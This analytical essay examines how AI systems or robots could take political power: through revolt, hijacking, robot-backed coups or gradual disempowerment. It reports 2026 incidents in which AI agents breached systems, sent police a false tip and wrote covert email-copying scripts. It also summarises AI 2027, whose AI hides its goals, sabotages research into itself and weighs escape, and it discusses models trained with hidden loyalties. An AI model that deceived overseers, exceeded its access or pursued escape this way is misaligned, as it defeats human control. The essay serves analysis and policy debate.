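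### Later disclosures

Companies and researchers disclosed more incidents over the following months. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists the first four in the table and notes that many of the year's incidents happened during tests.

| When | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2026 | Claude models, made by Anthropic | Accessed the systems of three organisations |
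| May 2026 | A Gemini model, made by Google | Breached the systems of three companies |
| June 2026 | An OpenAI research agent | Accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics |
| July 2026 | An Anthropic model | Sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip |
| October 2026 | About 40 agents, reportedly Gemini 4 Argon | Probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation |
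| Autumn 2026 | An OpenAI agent | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but never ran them |

*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip on 9 October. The police and the Medicare portal belong to the state, but nothing suggests that either agent was trying to weaken a government.

The October case was an experiment in which the company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop trying. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Epoch AI counted 36,411 requests to a test address in three hours. Epoch AI also received 487 messages through a hotline it had set up for the agents to contact its staff. It could not confirm which model was involved. The agents' instructions make their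 persistence less surprising, but an employer might give a robot similar instructions.

OpenAI disclosed the email scripts on 18 November. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company suspected, but was not certain, that they came from training meant to protect models against hidden malicious instructions.

That month, Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, also told Fox News that a technology contact thought superintelligence could be behind a series of outages. Investigations pointed to ordinary causes, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The Federal Aviation Administration's disruption followed a router installation, JPMorgan Chase had a software bug, and Microsoft had a network capacity problem.

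### What a robot revolt would still need

None of the agents in the Hugging Face attack or the later disclosures had a robot body. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that AI systems were already causing "significant loss of control events", but these had so far occurred in cyberspace. He said they could easily happen next in financial markets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That would be a disaster, and perhaps an AI takeover, but it would not depend on humanoid robots.

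OpenAI could start tens of thousands of agents at once because each needs only computing time, but a humanoid revolt would need many physical robots. The 1,200 agents that found one another outnumber the humanoids in AgiBot's planned theme-park deployment, one of the largest in the world. Robots also have to be near the places they are meant to seize. Seven hundred G1s, at about $13,500 each, would cost about $9.5 million. A government or a rich plotter could afford that, so cost is a smaller obstacle to a robot-backed coup than to a revolt by the robots themselves, since no human would buy robots for a revolt.

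Agents might get around the shortage by hijacking robots that other people own. DARKNAVY has shown that some humanoids are easy to take over, and the Hugging Face agents broke into a company despite its staff's efforts to keep intruders out. There is no known case of agents hijacking humanoids. If they did, software could start a revolt, and the robots would need no motive of their own.

**Lasting goals.** The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, and they pursued the company less once the attack yielded little about the scorer. Rebels who seize a capital have to hold it, which requires a goal that outlasts any single task. The incident shows that a trivial goal can lead to a serious attack, so a robot fleet could harm a government without trying to replace it. To bring about a revolution, the fleet would also have to keep people from restoring control.

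**Survival after discovery.** Many of the Hugging Face agents, including important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those agents noticed that their access no longer worked and waited.

The behaviour returned in new agents after the old ones were removed. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but new agents were communicating again two days later. Another group rediscovered the main board after 13 July. Copies of the same model in the same situation can repeat what their predecessors did without remembering it, so restarting a rebellious robot fleet with unchanged software might only delay the next attempt.

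The agents also benefited from going unnoticed. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. People would notice robots occupying a ministry within minutes and could start to cut their power and network connections. The robots would then have to defend their charging stations and communications against people who knew they were rebelling, which no machine in these cases has had to do.

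## Scenarios in which robots are used to take power by force

Software depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, so workers could stop an AI that rebelled today by refusing to provide them. The AI could avoid this by hiding its intentions until robots could do the same work. Other writers have described an outsider hijacking millions of robots, or a ruler replacing soldiers with machines that never refuse an order.

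### A revolt that waits for robots

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, describes a delayed revolt almost month by month. It has two endings. In one, people slow AI development down and keep control. In the other, which the writers found more plausible, the main events are:

1. In 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates most of its own research. Its system Agent-4 develops goals that nobody intended, and secretly does poor work on research that might expose them.
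2. Staff notice warning signs, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.
3. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 soon becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials.
4. In 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the matching argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production. People build the first factories on its instructions, and the robots from these factories help to build more. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.
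5. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor that serves them both. The public believes it is a peace agreement.
6. In mid-2030, this successor kills most people with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly have attempted a coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still have "pulled the plug". Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, told Filan (2026) in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the AI waits because it loses little by waiting and wants to be sure it can survive on its own. He admitted that it is slightly odd for the AI to be confident that humans will not retake control but unsure that it can do without them. The writers had not thought much about the exact timing.

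Lifland also explained why Agent-4 stays at the company instead of escaping like the rebellious AIs in many other stories. An escaped AI would find few powerful chips that nobody was watching, and people would unite against it if they noticed it spreading. If it stays, the company gives it computing power and introduces it to the government. Lifland thinks capable AIs at rival companies would probably make escape even less attractive, because people could use them to look for rogue systems. But if those AIs did what people wanted and could show that Agent-4 did not, Agent-4 might have to escape anyway.

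For the revolt to succeed, the AI has to hide its goals for years from people and from the other AIs that monitor it. It must pass those goals on to a successor, although human researchers do not know how to reliably instill their own goals in an AI. Officials must keep taking its advice, and robots must learn to do the work of miners, electricians and chipmakers. Tullock's paradox would not hold the AI systems back, because the revolt requires little individual courage from them. Single copies of Agent-4 do not try to avoid being shut down, and only the group as a whole tries to preserve itself.

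Robots arrive late in the *AI 2027* scenario. It describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of staying in control, a year before production reaches a million robots a month. The AI gains political power through advice and lobbying, and robots later allow it to kill the people it has been relying on. This AI takeover may not be a robot revolution, because humans would have lost control even without humanoids.

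The scenario also refers to "a variety of robots" and does not require them to look human. The forum essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* is more specific about humanoids, predicting that an AI would use them to operate machinery built for people rather than as weapons.

### A million robots a month

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the rapid self-improvement of AI had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved slightly earlier since their previous update. Those forecasts are for when AI will automate programming, which leaves open how quickly factories could build robots.

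*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study of the factories and parts that robots require, estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be 750 times that rate if all of them were humanoids. To reach it by the end of 2028, production would have to grow more than sixfold every year. American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War, when the government directed the economy.

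Denain and Rivière imagined that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand for them almost unlimited. They judged that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible. Part of the delay would come from building new factories, which takes six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West.

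The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in their calculation needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Making twelve million humanoids a year would require 72 million planetary reducers, 24 times present output. Denain and Rivière think a tenfold to thirtyfold increase is plausible by 2030 under very strong demand, so the parts would probably arrive about two years later than *AI 2027* requires.

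The comparison is somewhat unfair because Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build robots. *AI 2027* relies on robots building robots under the direction of a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The scenario also doesn't specify how complex its robots are. Manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, so a million simple machines a month would be unremarkable. But a million capable humanoids a month by the end of 2028 is hard to believe without superhuman management. A slower build-up would give people more time to discover the AI's intentions.

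### Whether a takeover needs bodies

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone at which an AI could maintain itself and keep growing even if every human died. The AI would have to run the mines, power stations, chip factories and robots that it depends on. Cotra called this plausible within five to ten years.

In a joint interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, with a median of fifty years. Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by their intelligence, which is improving quickly, while Lee thinks their bodies are a serious obstacle too. Even a very intelligent robot is not much use if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow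 motor. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives an example of this dependence on human maintenance. The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record had a human support crew behind it in case something broke.

Lee also doubts that machines could learn everything they would need from books. If every worker in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the equipment and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

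Other writers think an AI could take over without robots. The simplest method is to have people do the physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear head cameras and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lifland mentions *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a scenario in which an AI releases a disease and gives the vaccine only to countries that help it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could win by outnumbering people and controlling more resources, if they worked together. Cotra adds that a very capable AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves instead of using robots.

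The opposite view is that an AI relying on human labour could never take over, because the workers could stop working. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes the work of tens of millions of people. Lee thinks the number will stay large, because the jobs are spread across the world. Even if a robot in a Chilean mine can do 99 per cent of the work, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

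This objection is strong against an AI that wants to kill everyone, but much weaker against one that wants to rule. Human dictators also depend on farmers and electricians, and most of those people keep working. To stop an AI by striking, workers would have to know that it had taken power, and enough of them would have to refuse to work at the same time. Tullock's paradox would hinder them, since each striker would risk punishment while adding very little to the chance of success. They would also have to accept the consequences of shutting down power stations and data centres that hospitals use.

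The number of workers still matters because, as Cotra points out, coercing a few thousand people is much easier than coercing tens of millions in rival countries. Whether an AI needs robots therefore depends on its aim. It could govern through human officials and workers, perhaps without their realising it, but it would need a very large number of machines to survive without people. Even then it might not kill everyone. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would do so at below 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

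### Hijacking millions of robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of mass hijacking. The research organisation RAND published it as a working paper in April 2025 and issued a further edition that September. The study considers what would happen if robots became common before *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. An enemy might then be able to take control of millions of robots with a single software update.

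An attacker would use a weakness shared by many robots to send them harmful instructions, and the robots' own AI would work out how to carry these out in each place. The robots would need to move around and handle objects well, and have enough onboard computing power to run an advanced AI model.

In the scenarios Vermeer and colleagues describe, the harm depends on who the attacker is. An individual might use a stolen robot to stalk or assault somebody. An organised group could run an anonymous terror campaign. In the worst cases, a hostile state might attack a whole country with robots that the country's own citizens had bought.

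The main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks. Other vehicles block the motorways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the danger area, and the United States loses a third of its container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow if robots had taken over the repair jobs and few people still had the skills.

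The paper's argument from numbers is less convincing. It warns that robots in the United States will vastly outnumber the officials who have to protect people from them, but it compares the federal government's civilian and military workforce with global figures for robots of all types, including drones and driverless vehicles. An attacker could use only the robots in the United States that share a single weakness, and the figures do not show how many would.

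For a rough illustration, suppose a country has a million humanoids. Thirty per cent run software with the same flaw, half of these are charged and connected when the attack comes, and 5 per cent of those are close to a place that matters:

1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 7,500

With these invented figures, there would be enough robots to damage many sites on the same day, but too few to control a country's cities. The share of robots with the same flaw could be higher, because AgiBot and Unitree together made about 55 per cent of the humanoids shipped between July and September 2026, and competing makers may buy the same software or components.

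A better objection is that destruction does not bring political power. None of the RAND scenarios ends with the attacker in government. Owners would start unplugging their robots once they learned of the first attacks, and the state would still have its army. The attacker could try to overcome this by coordinating with a foreign invasion, using the robots to block roads to military bases, or by demanding concessions in return for stopping. The DARKNAVY demonstration showed that an outsider can take over humanoids, but nobody has tried to use them to force a government to surrender.

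The attacker might also be an AI. The Sociable's *A cyberattack or software update could trigger a robot insurgency* (2025) reported that the April version did not mention AI systems going rogue. The September version lists misaligned and rogue AGI among the possible attackers. If an AI hijacked other people's robots without a human ordering it to, that would be a robot revolt as well as a hijacking.

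### Safeguards against hijacking

Vermeer and colleagues recommend that robots have only the abilities their jobs require, because a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hijacked humanoid. They would keep robots out of military command centres and the Oval Office, and ban the sale of armed, AGI-controlled, general-purpose robots to civilians. Their other suggestions, which they present as examples for governments to weigh, include:

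- keeping AGI out of the software that controls a robot's movements;
- blocking wireless signals, apart from an encrypted channel for authorised human controllers;
- installing updates only while the robot is at rest and plugged in to an authorised charging station;
- fitting receivers that let people order a robot to shut down safely or keep away from a site.

Some of these safeguards would create new weaknesses. Updating robots by cable makes them harder to attack in the street, but if a thief has the manufacturer's update key, every robot could still install a harmful update the next time it charges. The encrypted channel would let the authorities stop a hijacked fleet, but it would give the same power to anyone who stole their codes, including an official planning a coup.

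The advice to build specialised robots also conflicts with the reason for buying a humanoid, which is that it can do many jobs. Vermeer and colleagues accept that nearly all, if not all, broad restrictions would harm the economy, and think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings. They also warn that inspecting large numbers of robots would be difficult and that a company could obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose.

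### Coups without soldiers

In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start. Most people who try to take power illegally face the same risk, because they need other people to use force for them, and those people can refuse.

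Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that obedient machines would remove this check. With humanoids, such a coup might proceed as follows:

1. A government replaces part of its guards, police or army with robots.
2. One person or a small group gains control of them that nobody else can override.
3. The robots occupy the parliament, ministries and broadcasting stations, and arrest people who might organise resistance.
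4. Other armed units stay out of it, because they cannot communicate or believe that the coup has already succeeded.
5. Officials, banks and power companies go on working under the new ruler.

The plotters could gain control of robot soldiers in several ways. In the simplest, engineers openly build the robots to obey the head of state, so a president who ignores an election result would control them without needing to deceive anyone.

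A *secret loyalty* is harder to arrange but could fool the whole government. A few people at an AI company would train a model to behave normally until it received a signal from them or recognised a chance to help them. If the company used that model to build its next one, the loyalty might pass from one generation to the next until the army bought a model that had it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does almost the same thing when it designs Agent-5, except that it serves its own goals rather than a human's.

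A small group with exclusive access to an AI could use it to plan a coup, find out which officers might resist and break into the computers of units that stayed loyal to the government. In *AI 2027*, the White House worries about this kind of power when it increases its control over OpenBrain. According to Astral Codex Ten, even an AI that does what its makers want would by default leave power with a few dozen technology magnates and members of the executive branch, though they might be too divided to form a harsh dictatorship.

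The most serious objection comes from a reader who commented on Forethought's summary on the forum LessWrong. A plotter who relies on AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily use humans to keep it under control, so a misaligned AI could take power for itself. This should worry any plotter who understands it, but people who attempt coups already accept a risk of prison or death. The objection is also weaker against plans that use simple robots, because a machine that only has to keep everyone out of a building does not need to be intelligent enough to plan its own coup. Even if the AI did betray the plotters, the lawful government would still have fallen.

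Engineers could also build robots that refuse illegal orders, and these robots might refuse more reliably than soldiers, whom a general can frighten or bribe. But it is hard to decide who should tell the robot what is legal. In a disputed election, both sides claim to be the lawful government, and a robot that accepts the president's word on what is legal would follow the president's illegal orders. Requiring approval from several institutions would help, as long as no single person could change the software that enforces the rule.

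### Armed and police humanoids in 2026

No government is publicly known to have an armed humanoid force large enough to hold a capital. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) describes humanoids as promising for specialised industrial and healthcare roles, and separately describes how cheap autonomous machines are changing warfare. The best-known robots used in combat so far are drones. In 2025, according to Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, Israel attacked Iranian air defences with drones it had put in place beforehand, and Ukrainian intelligence agents hid drones in trucks to strike Russian bombers. States commanded the drones in both operations.

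Civilian owners, such as entertainment companies and research laboratories, control most humanoids, sometimes through remote operators. For many of these robots, the closest task to police work is guiding people in public places. Public information about military purchases is poor, so a government could secretly have a small force of humanoids.

Coup plotters who have drones might need humanoid robots only for indoor tasks, such as searching offices or capturing a minister alive. Current humanoids lack the dexterity for this work.

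### Which pathway needs the least

A coup needs the fewest robots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that plotters want to hold 20 buildings with 50 robots on duty in each, and that two more robots are charging or under repair for every one on duty. They would need 3,000 robots, which would cost about $40 million at the price of a Unitree G1. Manufacturers shipped more than five times that number between July and September 2026.

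| Pathway | People who must knowingly help | Robots needed | Main unproven abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | None, though tens of millions must keep working until robots replace them | Millions, if the AI is to survive without people | Hiding a goal for years, passing it on to new AIs and running an industrial economy |
| Hijacking | A small technical team, or none if the attacker is an AI | Thousands near important sites | Reaching a whole fleet, keeping control after discovery and forcing a government to give in |
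| Robot-backed coup | A leader and a few technicians, while other armed units stay out | A few thousand in one capital | Guarding buildings and arresting people reliably |

Hijacking robots just to cause harm requires the fewest new abilities, since researchers have already taken over humanoids. Turning that harm into political power is much harder. A revolt depends on the most things that nobody has seen an AI do, including the robot build-up.

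Of these scenarios, a robot-backed coup could change who rules a country with the fewest unproven abilities. Human leaders would provide the motive and the plan, and about half of ordinary coup attempts succeed even though soldiers can refuse to take part. Making robots openly loyal is easier than making them secretly loyal, because nobody has to hide the loyalty in the software or get it past an inspection. The robots would still have to get better at handling people. A government would then have to buy a few thousand of them and let one person control them all, which no government is known to have done.

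## Scenarios in which humans lose political power without a revolt

Unlike a robot-backed coup, gradual displacement does not require anyone to want to seize power. Citizens might keep their votes and even grow richer while their governments have less and less reason to listen to them. No state has reached that point, and the law still treats robots as property.

### Why governments listen to people

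*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence their governments both deliberately, for example by voting, and without trying, because governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police. The sociologist Charles Tilly thought this need had pushed states to give people more of a say. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights.

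If machines supplied the work, the taxes and the soldiers, governments would need people less:

1. Firms replace workers with machines because competitors that do so have lower costs.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so the government relies more on taxing the profits that machines make.
3. The government automates its offices and police, partly to keep up with rival states.
4. Strikes, tax boycotts and refusals to serve now cost the government little.
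5. People can still vote, but a government that ignores them or cuts back their rights has less to lose.

As an invented example, suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If half of them stopped working and buying for a month in protest, it would lose about 3.3 per cent of its revenue for the year. If machines had reduced that share to 10 per cent, the same protest would cost it about 0.4 per cent.

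Economic figures show little of this so far. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60 per cent of America's national income for more than a century. A long fall in that share would be an early sign of displacement.

The argument covers AI in general, and software could do much of the work without robots. Humanoids would matter most in jobs that need hands, such as nursing, repairing power lines and policing. If software had taken most office jobs, a government would still fear strikes only by workers in these physical jobs. Replacing workers would count as a robot revolution only if humanoids were needed to remove this last source of pressure on the government.

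The closest existing comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil money has made life comfortable for many citizens, but they have little political power. That combination makes the comparison more useful, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could become both prosperous and powerless.

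Norway has earned large sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, so this kind of income does not always free a government from accountability to its citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which supports the advice in *Position* to tax AI early, before governments lose their incentive to look after people.

### Whether voters, owners and courts could keep control

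*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, argues that people would keep economic power because they would own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies could push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them, and governments could tax what was left. People without capital could live on the tax revenue.

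Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution shifts the burden of supporting people from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments can't put pressure on the government by withholding taxes, and it can stop their payments. People who own property are safer, but only while the state protects it.

The power to vote is another safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form called the "A-corp" for AI agents, accepts that AI will become a larger part of the economy but expects humans to keep voting, electing representatives and regulating AI. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Courts could still overturn a law, but if AI systems had made it too complicated for people to understand, people would need other AI systems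 to challenge it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that much of this would be good, because an honest and competent AI might govern better than selfish and short-sighted humans. It suggests giving every citizen an AI that represents their political interests. People can take an AI's advice without losing control, provided they can dismiss the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so depending on machines or delegating to them for a time is not enough.

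Kulveit and colleagues have more trouble explaining why the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were honest, the systems would warn them that they were about to lose control, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that all humans could lose power even if developers learn to make AI do what they intend, but that this is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It gives no probability for any of these outcomes.

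Rulers can keep a title after losing the power that went with it. The British king still appoints the prime minister, but voters in effect decide who it will be. English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, so their history is a poor precedent for losing power peacefully.

The objection about leaders is strong, but it mainly concerns who would end up with power. Citizens would still be displaced if only owners and officials kept control.

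People might also notice the problem and correct it, since gradual displacement would give them more time than a coup. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But many governments eventually restricted tobacco, so the example shows that a rich industry can delay a correction for a long time, not that it can prevent one.

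### Robots as the majority of voters

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a more extreme version that ends in omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, without anyone intending it. They present this scenario as possible but not inevitable.

In one scenario, language models take over business correspondence by 2026. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, until perhaps 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities are robots. They are patient listeners, and many people come to think of them as friends. By 2028 or 2029, people widely debate whether robots are sentient, and many robots argue that they are, because people have trained or asked them to. More and more places give certain robots the same legal rights as humans, and some ban people from owning intelligent robots. Human politicians come close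 to promising that they will follow an AI's advice, and in some countries AI systems later run for office.

In one scenario, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They promise to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and then most of the electorate. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Machines kill the people who rise up violently, and most of the rest starve.

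The dates are much too early. A city of 10 million people would need about 200,000 humanoids for them to make up 2 per cent of its people and humanoids combined. That is nearly four times as many as manufacturers shipped worldwide between January 2025 and September 2026. The events could still happen in the same order, but more slowly. Almost every step requires a human decision, and the decisions get harder to reverse.

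| Step | What people must decide | How they could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models handle business letters | Managers adopt them | Easily, while staff still know how to do the job |
| Humanoids become common | Households and firms buy them, and regulators allow it | By buying fewer, at a cost that grows as people lose skills |
| Robots gain legal rights | Legislators or judges grant them | By passing a new law, though robots with property could fight it in court |
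| AI systems hold office | Voters elect politicians who obey an AI, then legislators let AI systems stand | At the next election, while most voters are human |
| Robots earn and spend their own money | Employers hire them as legal persons, and governments let them keep their pay | By seizing their property, at the risk of an economic collapse |
| Robots become most of the electorate | Legislators give them the vote and do not limit their numbers | Only with the robots' agreement, or by force |
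| Solar panels replace farms | Landowners and governments choose them, but humans now have little say in either | By replanting, if enough people survive |

The scenario does not examine the most important decision, which is to give robots the vote. Existing voters have become a minority before. In 1918 the British Parliament increased the electorate from about 8 million people to about 21 million. Many of the new voters had fought in the First World War or worked in its factories, so the state had recently depended on them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that states respond to those they depend on, a state that depended on robots might respond to them too. But while robots are property, their owners are the ones who can threaten to withdraw their labour. Robots could make that threat themselves if they were legal persons.

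Robots also differ from every group that has won the vote in that a factory can make more of them. If robots could vote in a country with 300,000 voters, anyone who could afford 300,001 robots could buy a majority. This would cost about $4 billion at the price of a Unitree G1. If the robots voted as their makers wished, a manufacturer would rule the country. A legislature that gave robots the vote would have to decide whether each copy counted as a separate voter, and it could avoid much of the danger by capping their numbers.

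Until robots are a majority of voters, humans could undo most of these steps at an ordinary election. After that, humans would need the robots' consent, so their loss of power could become permanent under the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Giving robots more limited rights would not automatically lead to that outcome. Salib and Goldstein, who want AI systems to have contract and property rights to reduce conflict, would forbid them from investing in political influence.

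### The law on robot persons

*Legal personhood* is the status of holding rights and duties in law. Companies have it, so they can own property and go to court, but they generally cannot vote. The City of London is a partial exception, because firms there appoint voters for local elections according to the size of their workforce, and these voters outnumber the residents. The voters are still human, but the arrangement shows that a legislature can let organisations outvote residents.

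The best-known proposal for robot personhood was meant to settle who pays after an accident, and it did not include a right to vote. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for paying for any damage they caused.

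More than 150 experts signed an open letter in 2018 against giving robots legal personality, and the European Commission never turned the idea into law. The European Parliament changed course in 2020, when it declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the organisations that supply and use AI systems, not on the systems themselves.

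Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny it to animals or parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from marrying, owning property or running companies.

A later legislature can repeal such a law as easily as an earlier one passed it. The bans still make it less likely that robots will become voters, because repeal would be another public decision that opponents could campaign against. They do little to prevent the less visible process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a machine can replace a taxpayer or a police officer while remaining property.

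### Ministers and citizens in name only

Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in October 2017 that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics. The announcement served mainly as publicity, and Sophia gained no independent political power.

In the 2024 British general election, a businessman named Steve Endacott stood for Parliament and promised that an AI version of himself, "AI Steve", would guide his votes there. Endacott was the legal candidate. His campaign resembles the stage in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario when human politicians promise to follow an AI, but he received only 179 votes.

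Albania went furthest in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella has no physical body, and the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it. If officials simply accepted its choice of contract winners, it would have real influence over public money, whatever its title. But the prime minister can rewrite it or switch it off, so it has less independence than a human minister, who can at least resign in protest.

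Whether people can overrule an AI system, and whether they ever do, is a better test of its power than its official status. A program with no official status that decides who receives a pension has more power than a robot citizen if officials approve all its decisions without reading them. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much governments use AI in policymaking, legal processes and security forces. News reports of AI systems being appointed to government posts are a poor guide to this use, and no country is known to have given an AI system a vote.

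### People against robots

If people see displacement coming, they may attack the machines. Europol, the European Union's police agency, imagined this in a report about the year 2035, published on 8 December 2025 (Riehle, 2026). The report describes robots delivering parcels and cleaning transport hubs. According to To Vima, it says "displaced workers" in poor urban areas with high unemployment might protest and attack robots.

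Europol imagines "bot-bashing" and riots by people demanding that society "put people first" (Hart, *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035*, 2025). In other scenarios, criminals hijack care robots to spy on families, and robots steal evidence or escape after the police seize them.

These are foresight exercises to help police prepare, and Europol assigns them no probabilities. Martim Brandão, a roboticist at King's College London, told Hart that hacked home robots were plausible but that he knew of no evidence for the forecast of violence against automation. He was more worried that police and intelligence agencies would themselves exploit weaknesses in robots. That worry is also relevant to the other pathways, since an official who can break into household robots is closer to being able to hijack a fleet.

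People have already attacked robots, but seldom for political reasons. Vandals in Philadelphia tore apart hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in 2015. People in Chandler, Arizona, attacked Waymo's driverless cars at least two dozen times in the two years after testing began there in 2017, throwing rocks and trying to force cars off the road. Children have punched and kicked robots that asked them to stop. These attacks show that some people dislike machines or enjoy tormenting them, but they are far from an organised movement against machines.

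A small protest in San Francisco in 2017 got a security robot taken off the streets. An animal charity had been using the robot outside its building, and homeless people nearby accused the robot of harassing them. Somebody reportedly covered it with a tarpaulin, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. The charity could easily remove the robot because it did not depend on it.

Workers can resist more effectively by striking than by vandalism. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Workers have had less reason to strike over humanoids so far, since few of the robots are used in factories or warehouses. A union that negotiated limits now would be bargaining over plans, while employers still needed its members. If it waited until the robots could run the factory, a strike might only speed up their introduction.

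### Whether unrest would prevent displacement

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* describe how one loss of influence leads to another but neglect how people might resist each loss. Jedlička expects that people who lose work or independence could organise against those whose jobs and wealth depend on AI. Many of the displaced workers would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were.

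Jedlička gives two precedents from England. The Luddites, textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. These examples support his claim that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. He accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived, and Parliament responded to the Luddites in 1812 by making machine-breaking punishable by death.

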